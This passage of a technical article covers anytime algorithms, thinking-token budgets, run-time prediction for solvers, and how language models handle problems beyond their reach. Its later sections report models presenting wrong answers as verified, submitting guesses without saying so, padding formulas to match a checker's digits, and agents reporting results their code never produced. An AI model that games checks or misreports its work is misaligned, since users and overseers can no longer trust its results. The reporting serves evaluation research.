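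Doubling is the best growth rate. If each run is r times as long as the one before, the same calculation gives a worst-case factor that approaches r²/(r − 1). This is 4 when r is 2, and 4.5 when r is 1.5 or 3. Zilberstein et al. (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no other sequence of runs on a single processor beats a factor of 4. They also showed how to choose the best sequence when the system knows how likely different deadlines are.

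The factor of four applies to time, and the loss of quality depends on the profile. If the method improves little between 4 and 15 seconds, not knowing the deadline hardly reduces the quality of the result.

### Checking progress, and what a check costs

A fixed allocation doesn't adjust to what happens during the run. In the planner example, the better plan has a 50% chance of turning up in the first second, but the planner would run for two more seconds even if it did. Hansen and Zilberstein instead use a monitoring policy, a table that gives "stop" or "continue" for every combination of time used and quality reached. The designer computes the table in advance by working backwards from the end of the run, so the system only has to look up its current time and quality.

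Suppose the planner must act within three seconds, and checking whether it has found the better plan is free. It should stop as soon as it has. If it hasn't:

1. After two seconds, one more second is worth 50 − 10 = 40 points, so it should continue.
2. After one second, continuing is worth 50 − 10 points plus half of the 40 from step 1, which makes 60. It should continue.
3. At the start, continuing is worth 50 − 10 points plus half of 60, which makes 70.

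Monitoring therefore raises the expected result from 57.5 to 70, purely by saving time that the planner would have wasted.

Checks often have a cost of their own, because the system may need to compute how good its current answer is. Hansen and Zilberstein's second policy covers this by choosing how long to run before the next check, and whether to check at all. If each check costs C points, the planner has three sensible options:

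| Policy | Expected result | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Check after every second | 70 − 1.5C | C is below 5 |
| Check once, after the first second | 67.5 − C | C is between 5 and 10 |
| Never check, run for three seconds | 57.5 | C is above 10 |

These policies are optimal only if the chance of further improvement depends solely on the current quality. The system must also be able to measure that quality, which is often difficult. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that the shortest tour might be 100 miles in one routing problem and 250 in another, so the length of the current tour isn't enough to determine how much it could be improved. A bound on the error can help. In the errand example, a program given a minimum possible length of 20 blocks could calculate that its 26-block route was at most 30% too long.

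### Is a language model an anytime algorithm?

A language model has the first of Dean and Boddy's properties, since software can save the text so far and continue it later. By default it lacks the second, because a token limit can cut off its working before it gives an answer. Researchers can get an answer through "budget forcing", in which the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker at the cut-off and the model has to answer with what it has. If the model is about to stop too early, the software adds the word "Wait" and the model continues.

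Whether a model has the third property, steady improvement, is a question for experiments. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used budget forcing on two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, at every budget from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. They used 60 AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. These are some of the accuracies they report:

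| Thinking tokens | R1-32B, AIME | s1-32B, AIME | R1-32B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 48.2% |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 44.5% | 52.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | 53.1% |

Each column is a performance profile and can be used like the planner's. If there is no penalty for using tokens, the best budget in the table for R1-32B on AIME is 12,000 tokens. If the penalty for every 1,000 tokens is one percentage point of accuracy, the best budget is 8,000, and if it is three points, the best budget is 4,000.

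The best budget also depends on the problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems graded by difficulty, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. A single limit would therefore be too high for some problems and too low for others.

The curves clearly show diminishing returns, but the decline at the end is less certain. R1-32B's score on AIME falls by 0.9 percentage points, which is less than one problem, since each of the 60 problems counts for 1.7 points. On GPQA, its score falls from a peak of 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1%, a difference of about five questions.

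Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to models giving up right answers. They read 80 cases where a right answer became wrong, and in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected it. Caldarella and colleagues also saw models do this. It would be unwise to rely on Zhou and colleagues' totals for changed answers, because they don't fit their accuracy figures. After 12,000 tokens, they count 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. With one run on each of 60 problems, that would cut accuracy by more than 90 points, not the 0.9 they report.

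*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found much bumpier curves on smaller models. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 63% with 6,000 thinking tokens, 53% with 10,000, 73% with 20,000 and 67% with 24,000. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so much of this variation is probably noise.

Newer models show the same flattening. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared models at different effort settings, using results mostly from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raising OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort took about 1.7 times as many tokens and added 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond. In some other cases, more effort lowered accuracy. Thinking helped most on tasks where each step builds on the last, such as competition mathematics and programming, and less on tests of recall. An effort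 setting is closer to a contract than to an interruption, because the user chooses it before the model starts.

A performance profile has to compare the same problems at different budgets. A curve of accuracy against the length a model chose for itself is easy to mistake for one. When Zhou and colleagues let R1-32B choose its own length, it was right in 72% of runs shorter than 4,000 tokens and 45% of runs longer than 12,000, but the long runs were mostly on harder problems.

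The errand program's route can't get worse with time, because the program measures every route and keeps the shortest. A language model usually can't measure its answers this way, so if it reaches one answer at 4,000 tokens and another at 8,000, the later answer may replace a better one. This is Hansen and Zilberstein's problem of unobservable quality. If a system can test its answers, for example by running a program against its tests, it can keep the best one, and quality need not fall with more time.

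Comparing several attempts is a partial substitute. Iacobacci and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve each problem three times and then combine the attempts in a final call, with 6,000 thinking tokens for each of the four calls. This scored 80% on AIME 2024 and 73% on AIME 2025, compared with 67% and 60% for a single run of 24,000 tokens. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored the same either way on both tests.

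### Half a schedule and half a proof

A half-optimized schedule is useful for the same reason as the 26-block route, because the program moves from one complete schedule to another and only the quality changes. A half-written proof doesn't establish its claim, since a missing step might be false. Proof writing is therefore one-shot improvement in Dean and Boddy's sense. Horvitz and Klein's unfinished search did make a claim more probable, which helps someone who can act on a probability but not someone who needs a proof.

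For one-shot problems, the useful profile is the chance of having finished by each point in time. Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024), in *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, describe earlier work that used such profiles. They study robots that must find a plan and carry it out before a deadline, such as reaching a station before a bus leaves in 30 minutes, where getting most of the way there has no value.

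*Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar score for AI systems that respond to live input. A response is scored on its quality if it arrives by the deadline and gets zero if it is late. A quick reply such as "Let me think" does not receive credit for an answer that arrives ten seconds later.

When the budget runs out on a scheduling problem, the system should usually return its best schedule so far, because abstaining would throw away useful work. If it has a bound on how far that schedule is from the best possible one, it should return that too. This applies only if the schedule already meets every essential requirement, such as covering every night shift in a hospital rota.

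When a system is forced to answer early on a proof or a problem with a single right answer, its answer may be little more than a guess. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, R1-32B was right on 28.2% of AIME problems after 500 tokens. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, answering then is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.39 points. The system should also say that it stopped early, so that the user doesn't mistake the guess for a finished solution.

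Some one-shot problems can be split into parts that are useful on their own. If a model has finished two of a proof's four separate cases, it can return those two for someone else to check and continue. A chain of dependent steps may yield nothing useful until it is complete. A system that expects to run short of compute may therefore do better with a slower method that produces usable parts along the way.

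## How far the length of a computation can be predicted

To decide whether to start or continue a computation, a system needs to estimate how long it will take. No method can do this correctly and with little computation for every program, but statistical predictions can be good enough to act on for the kinds of problems that come up in practice.

### The halting problem and its bounded form

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will finish. The proof that no algorithm can solve it goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If someone had a checker that always answered correctly, they could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program loops forever if the answer is "finishes", and finishes if the answer is "loops". Either way the checker is wrong about this program, so a checker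 that is always correct can't exist.

With a budget, the question is whether the program will finish within, for example, a million steps. A computer can always answer this by running the program for a million steps, but the purpose of predicting the answer is to avoid that computation.

No general shortcut can predict whether a program will finish within a million steps. Suppose a predictor were always right and never took more than 1,000 steps. A program could run the predictor on its own code and have the answer after little more than 1,000 steps. It could then loop forever if the answer was "finishes in time" and stop immediately otherwise, which would make the prediction wrong. So a predictor that is always right must take nearly a million steps on some programs.

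The work can also be enormous compared with the length of the question. A limit of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write down, and each further digit multiplies the limit by ten. Theorists have proved that no algorithm can answer all such questions in time that grows only polynomially with their length. (The NP-hardness results for metareasoning are weaker, since nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast algorithms.)

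These proofs rule out a predictor that is always right, works for every program, and is much faster than running the program. Dropping any one of these requirements makes prediction possible. Running the program is reliable and general, but it saves no time. A predictor that handles only simple loops counting from 1 to n can be both reliable and fast. The most useful option for an AI system is a fast predictor that is sometimes wrong or sometimes returns "don't know".

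### How common the hard cases are

*Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) discusses programs that test whether other programs halt. These testers may answer "don't know" but are never wrong. Every such tester fails on infinitely many programs, but for any single program some tester gives the right answer, because a programmer can always add that answer to an existing tester.

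The share of programs whose halting is hard to predict depends on the programming language, sometimes because of arbitrary rules. Valmari imagines a version of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text is blank. Nearly all programs in this language are easy to predict, although it can express everything that C++ can. In some other languages, every halting tester fails on at least a fixed share of programs once large enough programs are included. For one simple theoretical computer, Hamkins and Miasnikov proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that a single method works on nearly all large programs, mainly because a random program soon runs off the end of the computer's memory tape.

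Neither kind of result applies to the programs people write, so researchers have to measure how predictable those are. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition, asking whether each one finishes on every input. GPT-5's F1 score, which is 1 when there are no missed cases or false alarms, was 0.98 on programs that finish and 0.97 on those that might not. It was much worse at proving its answers, and gave a valid proof only 41% of the time when it correctly identified a program that might run forever. Performance also fell on longer programs.

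The competition gives 2 points for correctly answering "finishes", deducts 32 if that answer is wrong, and gives 0 for "unknown". Answering "finishes" is therefore worthwhile only if the model is at least 94% sure. GPT-5 answered "unknown" just 0.5% of the time. The researchers also took ten answers from a model and recorded "unknown" if the answers differed. This raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, from 225 to 2,895. GPT-5 scored 3,520 under the same rule, which would have placed it second among the competition's conventional tools.

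### Predicting run time before the run

Many of the best results on predicting run time come from research on programs called SAT solvers. A SAT problem has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, and the solver has to find values that satisfy every condition or show that no such values exist. SAT is NP-complete, and one problem can take a fraction of a second to solve while another of the same size takes many hours.

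In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) tested predictions of running time for 11 algorithms on 35 collections of problems. The problems included SAT, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, and mixed integer programming, which covers many planning and scheduling problems. For each SAT problem, they computed 138 features. Some were simple, like the ratio of variables to conditions, while others came from running a solver for two seconds and recording its progress.

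They ran each algorithm for up to an hour per problem, then trained models to predict the logarithm of the run time and tested them on new problems from the same collection. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did best overall:

| Algorithm and problems | Typical error of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Minisat 2.0, software verification | Factor of 1.2 |
| Minisat 2.0, mixed SAT competition problems | Factor of 3 |
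| tnm, random SAT problems with a solution | Factor of 8 |
| Gurobi, varied mixed integer problems | Factor of 15 |

Minisat's run times on the competition problems differed by a factor of almost a million, so an error of a factor of 3 is small. Even rougher predictions can be useful. SATzilla, a program that predicts which solver will be fastest on each problem, won five medals at each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions, even though its run-time predictions tended to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

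Making the predictions also takes time. On industrial SAT problems, which took Minisat an average of 1,146 seconds, computing all the features took 231 seconds, and the predictions were typically off by a factor of 3.3. A faster set of features took 24 seconds and gave a factor of 3.7, which is clearly a better trade-off. On the software verification problems, computing all the features took 59 seconds on average, while solving the problem took 0.89 seconds, so the table's most accurate predictions were useless for deciding whether to run the solver.

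Hutter and colleagues counted every run that reached the one-hour limit as taking exactly an hour, so their prediction errors don't measure how well a model can distinguish a two-hour problem from a two-year one. That distinction matters to someone deciding whether to allow more time, but not to a system with a one-hour budget.

### Predicting from the first thousand steps

A system can also start a run and use its early progress to predict how long the rest will take. Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues (2001), in *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, did this for solvers that fill in Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. Their main example had 34 rows and 34 columns, with 380 cells left to fill.

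The solver makes some of its choices at random, so its run time varies even on a single square. The researchers solved this square 4,000 times for training and 1,000 times for testing. They recorded 18 features at each of the first 1,000 choices, including the depth of the search and how evenly the empty cells were spread. They left out runs that finished within those 1,000 choices. A decision tree used summaries of the features to predict whether a run would be longer or shorter than the median. The baseline in the table always predicts whichever outcome was more common in training.

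| Solver | Test | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin square solver | One square, many runs | 96.3% | 48.9% |
| Latin square solver | Ten more squares, many runs each (average) | 81.2% | 49.7% |
| Latin square solver | Many squares, one run each | 71.5% | 53.9% |
| General SAT solver | One square, many runs | 60.3% | 51.7% |
| General SAT solver | Many squares, one run each | 71.5% | 52.6% |

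The 96.3% was the best result and shouldn't be taken as typical. Each of the ten additional squares needed its own model, trained on thousands of runs of that square. The 71.5% figures are a better guide for a system that sees each problem only once, though even there all the squares were the same size and had the same number of empty cells.

### Heavy tails and restarts

Some run times are hard to summarize with an average. *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) reports 10,000 runs of a randomized solver on the same small Latin square. In half of the runs, the solver backtracked (undid a choice) at most once, but 0.5% of runs were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5% were unfinished after a million.

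They describe these run times as heavy-tailed. The chance that a run takes longer than x falls roughly in proportion to x^−α, where α is between 0 and 2. This is much slower than in more familiar distributions, where the chance falls exponentially. In theory, the variance is infinite, and so is the mean if α is 1 or less. The average length of the Latin square runs kept jumping as more were added, because a single extreme run could outweigh thousands of short ones.

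A solver can avoid very long runs by stopping early and restarting with new random choices. Suppose the timetabling solver restarts after every 1,000 backtracks. Each run has an 80% chance of success, so the solver needs 1.25 runs on average, or at most 1,250 backtracks. Without restarts, the average is at least 50,000 backtracks, because 5% of runs take more than a million. Gomes and colleagues measured speedups of up to 100 times on hard problems in planning, scheduling and circuit design.

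Other solvers gain much less from restarts. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) reports an average speedup of about 1.4 times for ProbSAT, a solver that searches by making small changes to a complete set of values.

The best restart time depends on the distribution of run times. As Horvitz and colleagues explain, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that a fixed cutoff is optimal if the system knows this distribution and can't observe anything else about the run. They also found a schedule of increasing cutoffs that works without knowing the distribution and is worse than the optimal cutoff by only a logarithmic factor.

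A system that can observe the run may do better than any fixed cutoff. Horvitz and colleagues considered a policy of observing each run for 1,000 steps, then restarting if their model predicts a long one. For their main Latin square, they calculated an expected solution time of 27,000 steps, compared with 38,000 for the best fixed cutoff.

### What the time already spent reveals

Even if a system can observe nothing but the clock, a long search without a result is evidence. Suppose a problem has an even chance of being solvable by the system's method. If it is solvable, the time to a solution is exponentially distributed with a mean of 8,000 tokens, so the chance of still having no solution after t tokens is e^(−t/8,000). If it isn't solvable, the search never succeeds. Bayes' rule then gives:

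P(solvable | no solution after t tokens) = e^(−t/8,000) / (e^(−t/8,000) + 1)

After 16,000 tokens, the chance of success is e^−2 / (1 + e^−2), or about 12%. Horvitz and Klein used the same rule for unfinished proofs, but here an unsuccessful search makes success less likely.

Because an exponential distribution is memoryless, a solvable problem is always expected to take another 8,000 tokens, no matter how many the system has already used. The only reason to stop is that the problem becomes more likely to be unsolvable as the system works. If the system earns 100 points for a solution and loses 5 for every 8,000 tokens it uses, it should stop when the chance that the problem is solvable falls to 5%, after about 23,600 tokens.

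Suppose instead that the time needed to solve a solvable problem has a heavy-tailed distribution with the same mean, where the chance of still having no solution after t tokens is (1 + t/4,000)^−1.5. The expected remaining time is then 8,000 + 2t tokens, so it grows as the search goes on.

| Tokens spent without a solution | Chance solvable, exponential | Expected remaining tokens if solvable, exponential | Chance solvable, heavy-tailed | Expected remaining tokens if solvable, heavy-tailed |
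|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8,000 | 50% | 8,000 |
| 8,000 | 27% | 8,000 | 16% | 24,000 |
| 16,000 | 12% | 8,000 | 8% | 40,000 |
| 32,000 | 1.8% | 8,000 | 3.6% | 72,000 |

After 32,000 tokens, the problem is twice as likely to be solvable in the heavy-tailed case as in the other, but a solution would take nine times as long on average. Assuming that the computation must be nearly finished by then is wrong in both cases, and badly wrong in the heavy-tailed one.

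The two cases also differ in whether restarting helps. If the problem is solvable and each run is independent, restarting every 4,000 tokens reduces the heavy-tailed average from 8,000 tokens to about 3,600. Restarting doesn't change the average in the exponential case. It also doesn't help if the long runs come from problems that take a long time on every attempt, which is why Gomes and colleagues ran the same problem thousands of times.

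### What carries over to language models

Like runs of a randomized solver, a language model's repeated runs on the same problem can differ greatly in length and outcome. There is some evidence that long runs are more likely to fail. *SEER* (2025) reports that when a small reasoning model repeatedly attempted one programming problem, its failed answers had a median length of 9,489 tokens, compared with 8,296 for its successful ones. Differences in difficulty can't explain the gap, since the problem was the same each time, but the case study covered only two problems.

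*Re²* (2026) also found that wrong chains of reasoning were noticeably longer, because many were attempts to patch a flawed beginning. Its method trains a model to abandon such attempts and start the problem again. Early in training, the model tended to restart when it was close to the length limit, kept switching approaches, or was checking cases by brute force, much like the attempt to factor 2019^8 + 1 that ended at 43. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the software cuts off part of the reasoning and adds an instruction to rethink the problem from scratch. The model can still read the text before the cut, so this is less of a fresh start than a solver's restart.

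It is less clear whether language models have heavy-tailed run times. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) found that a small number of failed runs reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. Because the limit cut these runs off, we can't tell whether they were slow or permanently stuck. The difference matters because restarting helps only if a new run has some chance of success.

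Most of the features used to predict solver run times can't be computed for a question in ordinary English, which has no list of variables and conditions to count. A short trial run is still possible, and a classifier can also use a language model's internal activations. But the predictors above were trained on many similar problems, and a general-purpose model may have few past attempts at anything like its current problem.

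The biggest difference from the worked example is that a language model can finish with a wrong answer. In that example, the system searched forever if the problem was unsolvable, so a long search was strong evidence of failure. If wrong answers took as long as right ones, a long wait would not be evidence of failure. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally likely at the start, right ones take 8,000 tokens on average, and wrong ones take 14% longer, as in the *SEER* example. If both times are exponentially distributed and the model is still running after 16,000 tokens, the chance that its answer will be right is about 44%, compared with 12% in the original example.

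## What language models do when a problem is beyond them

A language model that can't solve a problem may stop early, keep working until it reaches the token limit, or give a wrong answer as if it were right. It may also say that it failed, but models don't do this reliably without special training. The same model can respond differently to the same problem, depending on the prompt.

### Apple's puzzle study

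A 2025 Apple study started a long argument about why models stop early. The models it tested are now well out of date, but the argument led to several ways to check whether a model could not solve a problem or just did not write out a long answer.

Its main example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves. The same short procedure works for any number of disks, even though the solution gets much longer as n grows.

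In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this puzzle and three others: swapping two sets of checkers, ferrying people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks. They collected 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model.

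Accuracy fell to almost zero once puzzles passed a certain size, which depended on the model and the type of puzzle. The number of thinking tokens rose with puzzle size until about the same point and then fell, although most attempts were far below the token limit. This drop in token use was largest for o3-mini and smallest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In its failed attempts, Claude often settled on a wrong solution early and kept working on it for the rest of its thinking.

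The researchers also put the full solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. The models still failed at about the same number of disks, so their difficulty was carrying out a long procedure rather than finding it.

### Does the answer fit in the budget?

Critics suspected that the larger puzzles needed more text than the models could write. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a full list of moves for n disks takes about 10 × (2^n − 1) tokens.

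| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Share of 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

One full list of moves fits for 12 disks but not for 13. Apple's prompt told models to include complete lists in their working too, and a model that wrote the list both there and in its answer could manage only 11 disks.

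Lawsen argued that some of the "failures" were sensible decisions to cut a long answer short. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the accuracy precisely. For most users, the program would be a better answer than a list of 32,767 moves.

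Lawsen was also clearly right that Apple's study counted unsolvable puzzles as failures. Its river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

But truncation doesn't explain the main result. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the list takes up only 2% to 4% of the budget. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models may misjudge their limits and stop too soon. That may be true of some attempts, but in the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255, and leaving out later moves doesn't make an early one wrong.

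A small, steady error rate fits better. Suppose each token has a 99.9% chance of being right, and a single error ruins the list. The chance of a perfect list is then 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and almost zero for ten. Accuracy seems to collapse suddenly even though the error rate never changes, because each added disk roughly doubles the length of the list.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. A steady error rate doesn't fully explain this either, since it would put the first error at about the same move in every long list. Random sampling wasn't the main cause of the failures, since DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks with the temperature at 0, while with normal sampling it solved 18.2% of attempts at eight and collapsed at nine.

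### What later experiments found

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, but accuracy still collapsed by eight disks. They then had the standard versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time, with software that tracked the disks and blocked illegal moves. Accuracy collapsed even earlier. The models tended to loop through positions they had already visited, although they had access to all their previous moves and could end the game at any time. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the exact disk counts are uncertain.

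*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi, asking for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still failed at around eight disks. The number of tokens it used per request rose while it could still solve the puzzle and fell once it could not, which the researchers interpret as implicit recognition that the task was infeasible.

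Their next experiment makes that interpretation less convincing. When two agents took turns proposing moves, they began to struggle at only four disks, but their token use stayed high even when they failed. In most trials they moved disks back and forth, following the rules but making no progress. If low token use came from recognizing an infeasible puzzle, it is hard to see why it would disappear when two agents worked together.

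The same researchers found that a puzzle's size is a poor predictor of its difficulty. Gemini reliably solved the river-crossing puzzle for 100 pairs of people when the boat held four. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

Newer models still show steep declines in accuracy as problems get harder. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain difficulty, and the failures included confident wrong answers. The paper defines the collapse point as the difficulty at which accuracy falls fastest. Every declining curve has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that the decline is sudden.

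### How much effort goes into failed attempts

Puzzles with a known procedure are an unusual kind of hard problem. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, tested nine models on HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems in mathematics and physics. They sorted the problems into four levels by judging how hard each would be to solve. Models had one attempt at nearly every problem, and this table gives the average number of tokens on failed attempts:

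| Model | Already solved by people | Probably within reach | Needs major new insight | Would be a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101,700 | 81,900 | 81,600 | 73,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79,100 | 63,500 | 61,800 | 54,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31,300 | 24,300 | 22,100 | 19,900 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65,600 | 67,900 | 59,500 | 59,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60,900 | 53,700 | 60,600 | 64,100 |

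Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini used 27% to 36% fewer tokens at the hardest level than at the easiest. The easiest level has only ten problems, so its figures are unreliable. Claude solved three of them, and its average of 101,700 tokens covers only the seven it failed. Without that level, the declines are 10% for Claude, 14% for DeepSeek and 18% for Gemini, while Kimi's use rises by 19%. Even on potential breakthroughs, the hardest level, Claude used an average of 73,900 tokens before it gave a wrong answer.

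Wang and colleagues could read the full working of the three open-weight models, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. All three changed strategy more often per 1,000 tokens as problems got harder, and almost none of their responses were stuck in loops. The researchers suggest that models abandon each approach sooner on harder problems. But Kimi changed strategy most often and didn't use fewer tokens overall, so changing approach quickly doesn't necessarily make a model stop early.

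*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) seems to have found the opposite. Across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models, token use generally rose as problems got harder, and it stayed variable and often high on problems the models rarely solved. In an extreme example of a weak model that keeps going, Qwen3.5-9B used an average of 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B used 26,200 and got 67.5% right.

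The two results are compatible because the benchmarks contain very different problems. OckBench excludes problems on which a varied group of models averaged below 10% accuracy, and HorizonMath consists mostly of such problems. If effort rises with difficulty and then falls once a problem is far beyond a model's ability, as it did in Apple's puzzles, OckBench would mostly show the rise and HorizonMath would mostly show the fall. Running the same models on both benchmarks would test this explanation.

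From the problems that remained, Du and colleagues picked those where token use differed most between models, so the wide variation is partly a result of their selection. Effort can also fall and still be high, as Claude's 73,900 tokens show.

Token use is a poor general warning sign of failure. In all seven models for which Wang and colleagues give the comparison, wrong attempts used more tokens on average than right ones. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 82,400 tokens on wrong attempts and 43,800 on right ones. But most successes were on the easier problems, so difficulty explains some of that gap. Token use also differs greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed attempts averaged 23,100 tokens, about half the average for Claude's successful ones.

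### Wrong answers presented as right

A model can be wrong about whether it has solved a problem. In Apple's river puzzle, each actor has an agent, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues show an attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two pairs. The third crossing leaves the first actor on the far bank with the second actor's agent, while the first actor's agent is on the near bank. Claude missed this in its working and stated in its final answer that the solution met every requirement. Apple's standard prompt for the puzzle included a valid solution for two pairs as an example of the format.

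In other cases, a model writes in its working that it expects to be wrong. One HorizonMath problem asks for an exact formula for a number from knot theory. After many failed guesses, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote, "I'm going to fail. But I must output something." It then submitted another guess. Nothing in the submitted code showed that it was a guess. The task required a Python function that returned a solution, so the model may have had no accepted way to abstain.

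A model can also solve an easier problem instead of the one it was given. HorizonMath requires exact formulas, and some submissions matched the known digits without being legitimate formulas. One added π/104 to an expression, apparently just to make the digits agree. An automated checker rejected 50 numerically accurate submissions from GPT-5.6 Sol in one setting and 43 from GPT-5.4 Pro. These totals also include submissions that used other forbidden methods, such as numerical integration. Comparing only the digits would have greatly overestimated what the models could do.

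Long research tasks give a model more chances to report work that it hasn't done. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Fei, Liu and colleagues examined 800 runs by AI agents on 100 scientific tasks. Each run ended with the agent reviewing its own report, yet some reports still included results that the agent's code hadn't produced and methods that its logs showed it had never used. The researchers concluded that agents often fail to check their findings and revise those that don't hold up. They saw the same patterns in all eight combinations of model and agent software. An AI judge labelled the runs, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 50. However, the researchers consider the labels for failures of self-checking less certain than the rest.

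### When the question has no answer

In some experiments, researchers explicitly tell models that they may abstain. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues gave five small reasoning models 1,000 mathematics questions that had no answer, often because key information was missing. One question asks for the value of an expression containing the symbol ⊗ without defining it. The prompt told models to reply "I don't know" if a question lacked information or had no solution, and the limit was 10,000 tokens.

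| Model | Abstained correctly | Invented an answer | Reached no conclusion within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22% | 23% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 17% | 31% |

Permission to abstain wasn't enough to make the models abstain reliably. The larger models in each family did better, but even the best abstained on only about half of the questions. Four of the five were much more likely to run out of tokens than to invent an answer, as was Qwen3-14B.

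The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model correctly said "I don't know" at least once. The researchers conclude that the models recognize the flaw but don't act on it.

That conclusion may be too strong, because repeated interruptions give a model many chances to abstain. Qwen3-14B abstained at least once in 67% of the attempts that had run out of tokens, but on average it abstained at only 15% of the interruptions. That average was 87% for attempts that had ended in a correct abstention when left uninterrupted. In the failed attempts, the model seems to have recognized the flaw only intermittently.

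All five were reasoning models, so the experiment can't show whether training a model to reason makes it worse at abstaining. Liu and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, as earlier evidence that reasoning models are worse at abstaining. AbstentionBench tests unanswerable questions, not limited budgets. A missing definition is visible in the question, but the wording of a well-posed problem may not show that solving it takes 200,000 tokens. A model could therefore be good at recognizing unanswerable questions but bad at recognizing problems that exceed its budget.

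### A proof left openly incomplete

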